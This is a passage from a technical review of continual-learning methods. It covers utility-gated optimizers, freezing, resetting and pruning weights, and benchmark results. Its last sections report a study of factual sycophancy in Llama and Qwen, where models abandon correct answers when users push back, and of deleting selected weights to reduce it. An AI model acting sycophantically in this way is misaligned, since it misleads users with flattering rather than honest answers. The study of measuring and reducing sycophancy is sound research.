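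UPGD also needs tuning, which Elsayed and Mahmood list among its limitations. For every method, they chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy over the whole stream, which a real streaming learner can't do. The best values for UPGD-W also varied a lot:

| Stream | Noise | Decay rate of the utility trace | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.0001 |
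| EMNIST | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0 |

The best step size was 0.01 on all four. Elsayed and Mahmood suggest that a future method could search for good settings while it learns. They also note that utility ignores interactions between weights, and that every stream they used consists of fixed tasks with abrupt changes between them.

### Learning classes in turn

Later studies tested UPGD on a different problem, in which new classes arrive in groups and the network must recognise all of them at the end. In *FOGO*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) divided CIFAR-10's ten classes into five tasks and trained a ResNet-18 on each for 20 epochs (passes through the data) in batches of 128, with replay from a buffer of 200 old samples. They varied only the optimizer. Their method, FOGO, stores the directions of earlier updates and removes the parts of new updates that conflict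 with them.

The table shows results averaged over five runs for two orders of the classes. Every task has two classes in the first order, while the tasks in the second have four, two, two, one and one.

| Optimizer | Equal tasks: accuracy | Equal tasks: forgetting | Unequal tasks: accuracy | Unequal tasks: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 38.5% | 52.2 | 41.2% | 52.9 |
| Muon | 26.6% | 65.9 | 28.5% | 66.5 |
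| UPGD | 16.4% | 64.0 | 20.0% | 72.3 |
| FOGO | 43.8% | 50.3 | 44.5% | 52.7 |

UPGD did worse than both Adam and Muon, a recent optimizer that evens out the strength of the different directions in each update. UPGD's accuracy was 20.04%, with a standard deviation of 0.08. If this is an average over the five tasks, a network that could classify only images from the last task would score at most 20%. With unequal tasks, a network that assigned every image to the last class would score exactly 20%. The network trained with UPGD seems to have retained almost nothing from the earlier tasks, despite the replay.

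Nguyen and colleagues argue that UPGD under-protects the weights for earlier classes because it estimates utility on the current task. The gate formula suggests a worse problem, which is that UPGD treats the weights used to recognise an old class as harmful and gives them gates above 0.5. A weight W that multiplies the activation h in the logit for class k has a first-order utility of −(pₖ − yₖ)hW. If class k is absent from the current task, yₖ is always 0, so the utility is −pₖhW, which is negative for any weight that raises the logit.

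Suppose the network gives the absent class a probability of 0.1, h is 1 and W is 2. The utility is then −0.2. If the largest trace in the network is 0.2, the weight's gate is 0.731, so for the same gradient the weight moves 2.7 times as fast as the most useful weight. Replayed samples counteract this only to the extent that they contribute to the loss. The effect should be much weaker on Elsayed and Mahmood's label streams, because all the classes appear in every task.

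The step size may also have handicapped UPGD. The experiment used a learning rate of 0.002, with no separate tuning described for UPGD, while FOGO had many settings of its own. If forgetting is the average drop on the four earlier tasks, the figures for equal tasks imply that UPGD's best accuracy on each task averaged about 67%, compared with 80% for Adam. This would mean that UPGD also learned the new tasks less well. FOGO has another advantage because it relies on information about when each task ends, which is when it selects the directions to protect.

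In *Normative Loss Landscape Navigation*, Aguilar, Herbozo Contreras and colleagues (2026) tested UPGD on new classes and on familiar classes in new conditions. Split CIFAR-100 has ten tasks with ten new classes each. CORe50, a collection of images of everyday objects, has eight tasks that show the same classes under different conditions. They trained for 50 epochs per task on Split CIFAR-100 and 20 on CORe50. The table shows averages over five runs.

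| Method | CIFAR-100: accuracy | CIFAR-100: forgetting | CORe50: accuracy | CORe50: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 7.8% | 66.5 | 63.7% | 41.1 |
| EWC++ | 6.0% | 58.2 | 76.9% | 16.4 |
| UPGD | 8.5% | 53.1 | 67.4% | 33.6 |
| Replay | 9.2% | 73.4 | 77.4% | 23.9 |
| TMLN | 17.6% | 48.3 | 77.9% | 20.0 |

EWC++ is a variant of EWC. TMLN, Aguilar and colleagues' own method, takes smaller steps for weights that have high Fisher information or that contributed a lot to earlier learning. TMLN and replay each use a buffer of 500 old samples, but no buffer is listed for UPGD, so comparing UPGD with SGD and EWC++ is fairer.

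On CIFAR-100, UPGD forgot less than SGD but also learned less. It scored 34.8 points below a reference model on new tasks, while SGD scored 21.7 points below. The two effects roughly cancelled, and the difference in final accuracy is within the variation between runs. On CORe50, UPGD learned new tasks better than any other method and finished 3.7 points above SGD, but EWC++ finished 13 points above SGD. UPGD's larger gain on CORe50 is consistent with absent classes being its main weakness, though the two tests also used different networks and amounts of training.

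### Mathematics problems in order of difficulty

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Eliminating Catastrophic Forgetting in the Curriculum Learning of Math Reasoning Tasks*, tried UPGD on three language models with about 3 or 7 billion weights each. They trained the models on mathematics problems from three collections, starting with the easiest. Their own method, IV-EWC, is a form of EWC that computes importance from selected training examples and weakens the penalty as the problems get harder.

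The table averages their results over the nine combinations of model and collection, with four runs for each combination. Forgetting is the relative drop in accuracy on each level from just after learning it to the end. A negative value means training on harder problems improved performance on easier ones.

| Method | Forgetting | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1.3% | 64.9% |
| Replay | 1.8% | 64.4% |
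| A-GEM | 1.0% | 64.2% |
| EWC | 0.7% | 65.5% |
| UPGD | 0.6% | 65.2% |
| IV-EWC | −0.7% | 65.9% |

A-GEM adjusts each update so it doesn't conflict with the gradient on stored old samples. UPGD reduced forgetting in eight of the nine combinations, which is some evidence that the gate can help in models of this size. But the levels of difficulty are closely related, and even the unprotected models forgot very little, so any method had little to prevent. Yang and colleagues' results for UPGD and ordinary EWC are too close to show which is better for this purpose.

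## Freezing, resetting and editing weights chosen by a score

UPGD's gate slows changes to useful weights but never stops them. Other methods use a score to make a yes-or-no choice about whether to freeze, reset or delete each weight or unit.

### PackNet and the shrinking pool of free weights

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, used pruning to fit several tasks into one network. For each task, their method takes four steps:

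1. Train all the free weights on the task.
2. In each layer, set the smallest 50% or 75% of these weights to zero.
3. Retrain the remaining ones to repair the damage.
4. Freeze them permanently, and keep the zeroed weights free for the next task.

A new task can use the frozen weights but can't change them. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a study of radar signals, describes restoring the frozen weights after every optimizer step to enforce this. For an old task, a stored mask switches off all the weights added since, so the network computes exactly what it did before. The user therefore has to specify which task each input belongs to.

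Mallya and Lazebnik tested PackNet on a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet, adding tasks on birds, cars and flowers. Pruning half the weights raised the ImageNet error from 28.4% to 29.3%, and adding the other tasks didn't raise it further. PackNet chooses which weights to prune by their magnitude, which is a poor measure of utility. Wrong choices do limited harm, though, because retraining can repair them while the task's data are still available.

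Freezing weights leaves less capacity for later tasks. The table shows how the error on the car task depends on when the network learns it. A separate network for cars has an error of 14.0%.

| Position of the car task after ImageNet | Free weights | Error on cars |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67 million | 16.0% |
| Second | 50 million | 18.3% |
| Third | 37 million | 19.9% |

Each added task permanently takes a quarter of the free weights, so an eleventh task would have only about 3.8 million, less than 3% of the network. Giving every task an equal share avoids this decline, but *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that this requires knowing the number of tasks in advance. *Continual Learning Beyond Experience Rehearsal and Full Model Surrogates* (2025) assumes the number is known, and uses the term "capacity saturation" for when too few free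 weights remain to learn a new task.

### Training only the weights a new task is sensitive to

*FGGM* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) chooses a new set of weights to freeze for each task. Its method, Fisher-Guided Gradient Masking, scores each weight by its empirical Fisher on the new task's data, then adds up the scores in each row of a weight matrix. A row contains all the weights leading into one unit. The rows with the highest totals stay trainable, and the method sets the gradients of the others to zero.

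A masking rate α sets the threshold as a quantile of the scores. Tan and colleagues write that their main setting, α = 0.7, keeps the top 30% trainable. Their printed formula would keep 70% trainable, but their results fit the 30% figure, since the model learns less as α rises.

Elastic weight consolidation protects the weights with high Fisher information on old tasks. Tan and colleagues do the reverse. Because they have no old data, they train the weights with high scores on the new task and freeze the rest.

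The two-weight model shows when this works. Suppose task A has the input (1, 2) and the weights (0.5, 1) solve it exactly, but their prediction for task B is 1 too low. If only one weight can change, fitting task B raises the loss on task A by half the ratio of that weight's Fisher information on task A to its Fisher information on task B.

| Input in task B | Weight the method trains | Loss on task A | Loss on task A if it trained the other weight |
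|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | w₂ | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1.25) | w₂ | 1.28 | 0.5 |

In the first case, a small change to w₂ is enough because task B is very sensitive to it. In the second, w₂ has to change more, and task A depends on it heavily. The method makes the same choice in both cases because it uses only the Fisher information on task B.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark, one after another. They measured general ability as the average score on six standard tests that weren't part of the training. MIGU, the main method they compared theirs with, also updates only selected weights, but chooses them by the size of a layer's outputs.

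| Method | General ability | TRACE tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.5 | 31.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 50.9 | 49.2 |
| EWC | 50.8 | 49.7 |
| Replay | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| MIGU | 55.2 | 44.1 |
| FGGM, 50% frozen | 53.8 | 49.6 |
| FGGM, 70% frozen | 55.8 | 46.0 |
| FGGM, 90% frozen | 57.7 | 40.1 |

At the main setting, FGGM scored 4.9 points above full fine-tuning on general ability and 3.2 points below it on the TRACE tasks. With half the weights frozen, it was better than full fine-tuning on general ability and about equal on TRACE. It led MIGU by only 0.5 points on general ability and 1.9 on TRACE, with no figures for variation between runs. On a model with 7 billion weights, the leads were 1.9 and 2.1 points.

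The general score rose above its starting value, so it doesn't measure retention alone. Some training on TRACE evidently helps with the general tests, and freezing most of the model limits the damage from further training. A smaller learning rate might also limit the damage, but Tan and colleagues didn't test that or a random choice of rows. The best evidence that the choice matters comes from a variant that sums the scores by column instead of by row. It scored 53.2 on general ability and 43.2 on TRACE, worse than FGGM on both.

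The method may work partly because Adam can take full-sized steps even on weights with small gradients. *A Deafening Silence* found that forgetting is concentrated in the output embeddings of rare tokens. These rows have low scores on the new task, so FGGM would freeze them if the mask covers the output layer.

Because the mask changes with each task, FGGM doesn't run out of free weights. But it gives no lasting protection, since a row that one task relies on stays trainable whenever a later task is also sensitive to it.

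### Resetting units

Resetting addresses loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues developed continual backpropagation, which trains a network in the usual way but occasionally replaces a little-used unit with a fresh one. For each hidden unit i, it keeps a running score called the contribution utility:

uᵢ ← ηuᵢ + (1 − η) |hᵢ| Σₖ |Wₖᵢ|

Here hᵢ is the unit's output, Wₖᵢ is its outgoing weight to unit k, and η is 0.99. The score is large if the unit sends large signals to the next layer.

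To reset a unit, the algorithm draws new incoming weights from the distribution used at the start of training and sets the outgoing weights to zero. The new unit has no effect on the next layer at first, but its score is also zero, so the algorithm exempts it from further resets for a set number of updates. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 10⁻⁵, the algorithm replaces only one unit about every 200 updates.

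Setting the outgoing weights to zero removes the old unit's contribution, so in an ordinary layered network the immediate change in loss from a reset equals the old unit's feature utility. The contribution utility doesn't measure this change because it doesn't depend on the loss. In the version of the example with a hidden unit, the unit's output is 2.5 and its outgoing weight is 1, so its contribution is 2.5 whatever the correct answer is. Its feature utility is 4.375 if the answer is 3 and −3.125 if the answer is 0.

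Mozer and Smolensky's objections to judging units by their outgoing weights apply here too. Rescaling the unit itself doesn't change its score, but rescaling a unit it feeds does. Dohare and colleagues call their measure a heuristic and suggest passing utility backward from the loss instead, as Elsayed and Mahmood do.

Even so, on the sequence of two-way ImageNet tasks, the method preserved the network's ability to learn over 5,000 tasks and outperformed the other methods tested. The network's final accuracy on each task was only slightly better than that of a network restarted from random weights, but it learned much faster. On the 5,000th task, it reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data, while a restarted network took about 125.

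In another test, a network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time, while still training on all the earlier classes. By the end, an ordinary network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on all 100 classes. Continual backpropagation closed this gap, reaching 76.1% accuracy. In a third test, a simulated ant learned to walk with PPO but began to fail after about 3 million steps. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it kept improving for 50 million steps. Without the penalty, the results depended heavily on the settings.

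These tests don't measure forgetting. Dohare and colleagues acknowledge that their score is computed from only the current data, so a unit that matters only for an earlier task gets a low score and may be replaced.

Other methods detect inactive units directly. *Self-Normalized Resets for Plasticity in Continual Learning* (Farias and Jozefiak, 2025) resets a unit when the evidence suggests it has effectively stopped firing. If a unit's output is always zero on the current data, replacing it doesn't hurt performance on those data, but the unit may still be needed for inputs that haven't appeared recently.

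### Resetting single weights

Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025), in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, tested whether resetting individual weights works better than resetting whole units. At regular intervals, their method scores every weight by |gw|, the absolute value of its first-order utility on a small batch, and resets those that score below a set fraction of their layer's average.

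They trained networks with three hidden layers on 1,000 shuffled-digit tasks and compared this method with continual backpropagation and ReDo, which resets units with low activity.

| Network | Resetting units | Resetting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 100 units per layer | Stable | Stable |
| 100 units per layer, with layer normalization | Continual backpropagation declined; ReDo scored lower than weight resets | Stable |
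| 10 units per layer | Declined at first, then stable | Stable |
| 10 units per layer, with layer normalization | Declined steeply | Stable |

Resetting one unit in a layer of ten replaces a tenth of the layer, so resetting individual weights instead should help. Layer normalization subtracts the layer's average from each unit's output and divides by the standard deviation. Resetting a unit changes the average and the standard deviation, which shifts the normalized outputs of all the other units. The new unit therefore affects the next layer even though its outgoing weights are zero, which may explain why resetting units does worse with layer normalization.

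When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the smallest weights instead of those with the lowest |gw|, the method helped little or not at all. Resetting the chosen weights to new random values maintained plasticity, but setting them to zero mostly did not.

Resetting weights had a smaller advantage in a vision transformer, an image network built like a language model. All the reset methods did about equally well on the first 19 of 20 tasks. On the last task, only weight resets remained stable, though the network still learned less well than one trained from scratch. The comparison favoured weight resets because they covered the whole network, while unit resets covered only the fully connected layers.

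Like other first-order scores, |gw| shrinks towards zero as the network's errors shrink. Once the network has learned its current task well, a method that uses |gw| to choose which weights to reset can therefore reset weights that the task depends on. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues think resets probably make forgetting worse, and suggest computing the scores on data from earlier tasks as well.

A penalty can also reset weights gradually. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes L2 Init, which pulls every weight towards its initial value. Weights that barely affect the loss drift back to their initial values, while the gradient of the loss keeps useful weights from doing so.

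### Deleting weights that support an unwanted behaviour

Developers can also use utility scores to remove a behaviour from a finished model. They score each weight on examples of the unwanted behaviour and on examples of behaviour they want to keep, then choose weights that score high on the first and low on the second. They can delete these weights, or retrain only these weights on better responses. Deletion needs no further training, but it can only set the weights to zero.

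Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, used deletion to study factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user disagrees with it. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and gave each weight two scores:

- The pruning score is the weight's average first-order utility on 512 sycophantic responses. A high score predicts that deleting the weight will make those responses less likely.
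- The preservation score is the average absolute value of its first-order utility on 512 ordinary responses, half of them to factual questions and half to general instructions.

In each weight matrix, they protected the 0.005% of weights with the highest preservation scores. They ranked the other weights in each matrix by pruning score, converted the ranks to percentiles, and deleted the 1,000 weights with the highest percentiles in the whole model, or about one weight in ten million.

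Shapira and colleagues chose percentiles because the scale of the scores can differ between matrices. With percentiles, each matrix loses roughly the same tiny fraction of its weights, however large its scores are. But this gives up one advantage of utility, that its values are comparable across layers.

The table shows how often the models gave in to the user on new questions.

| What the user does | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
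|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubts the right answer or suggests a wrong one, in the wording used to choose the weights | 57.4% | 37.5% | 51.3% | 29.4% |
| Challenges the model's answer | 84.7% | 48.6% | 38.1% | 14.8% |
| Gives an argument for a wrong answer | 89.7% | 55.4% | 72.1% | 45.5% |

Deleting 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same matrices changed these figures by at most half a point, so the scores identified weights that matter for the behaviour. On 12 tests of other abilities, the largest drop from deleting the chosen weights was 3.2 points for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. One system prompt against sycophancy lowered Llama's rate in the first row to 21.8%, but it lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, from 57.0% to 35.9%. The same prompt hardly helped Qwen.

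The main side effect was that the models also became less likely to accept correct information. Shapira and colleagues measured how much a claim changed the log-odds of the answer it supported, where the log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)).

| Claim | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user, when the model was right | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
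| Correct answer from a reliable source, when the model was wrong | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

The edit reduced the influence of the reliable correction by 53% in Llama and 25% in Qwen. It reduced the influence of the user's mistake by 35% in Llama and 42% in Qwen. Both models therefore became less responsive to claims in general, and Llama didn't become better at distinguishing good claims from bad ones.

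The preservation score couldn't prevent this because its examples contained no corrections from reliable sources. Shapira and colleagues left them out to test whether the two behaviours depend on the same weights. When they repeated the selection using claims from reliable sources instead of users, about a third of the chosen weights were the same. The overlap suggests that adding such corrections to the preservation examples might protect some useful updating, but the edit would then probably remove less sycophancy.

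Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores interactions between the weights, because it deletes all 1,000 together without recomputing the scores. But they use the scores only to choose which weights to delete. They measure the effects on the edited model, so errors in the scores make the edit less effective but don't distort its reported results.

### Certainty and the cost of a wrong score

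Freezing a weight keeps it at its old value (apart from any weight decay), while a weight that is only slowed can still end up far from its old value. Freezing also works with Adam. Adam rescales gradients, so it can cancel a gate that only shrinks them, but a gradient that is always zero stays zero.

But freezing a weight doesn't preserve the behaviour it supports, because other weights can still change. In the earlier two-task example, freezing w₂ left a loss of 1.13 on task A because training moved w₁. PackNet preserves old behaviour exactly, but only because it also switches off the weights added later.

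A yes-or-no choice also makes small errors in the score matter more. Two weights with almost equal scores get opposite treatment if the threshold falls between them, whereas a graded method treats them almost alike. When Shapira and colleagues repeated their selection with new samples of the same kinds of examples, 15% to 30% of the chosen weights changed.

The consequences of a mistake depend on whether a method freezes, resets or deletes weights. Freezing a useless weight wastes capacity, permanently in PackNet and for one task in FGGM, while failing to freeze a useful weight exposes it to full-sized updates. Resetting a useful weight immediately destroys what it had learned. Deleting one from a finished model does the same, but developers can test the edited model before releasing it and restore the original if necessary.

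Tan and colleagues chose hard masks because they expect partial updates to cause gradual forgetting when tasks conflict. They concede that hard masks may restrict learning too much when tasks have a lot in common. They didn't compare hard and graded masks based on the same Fisher scores, so their results don't show which is better.

*SPARS* (Aldaajani, Hakami and Thafar, 2026) combines the two approaches. It freezes the most important weights, penalises changes to weights near them in the network, and leaves the rest free to change. All tasks share one frozen region, which left more than 60% of the weights available for future tasks in a test on small photographs. When the network had to distinguish classes from all the tasks, it scored 6% better than the strongest competing method. *SPARS* also replaces the network's usual classifier at test time, so the gain may not come entirely from how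 it treats the weights.

Most of these methods require information that a streaming learner doesn't have. PackNet needs a signal when a task ends, FGGM needs a sample of the new task's data before training on it, and editing needs two prepared sets of examples. Resets can run on a fixed schedule without this information, but a streaming learner has no stored data to relearn what a mistaken reset destroys.
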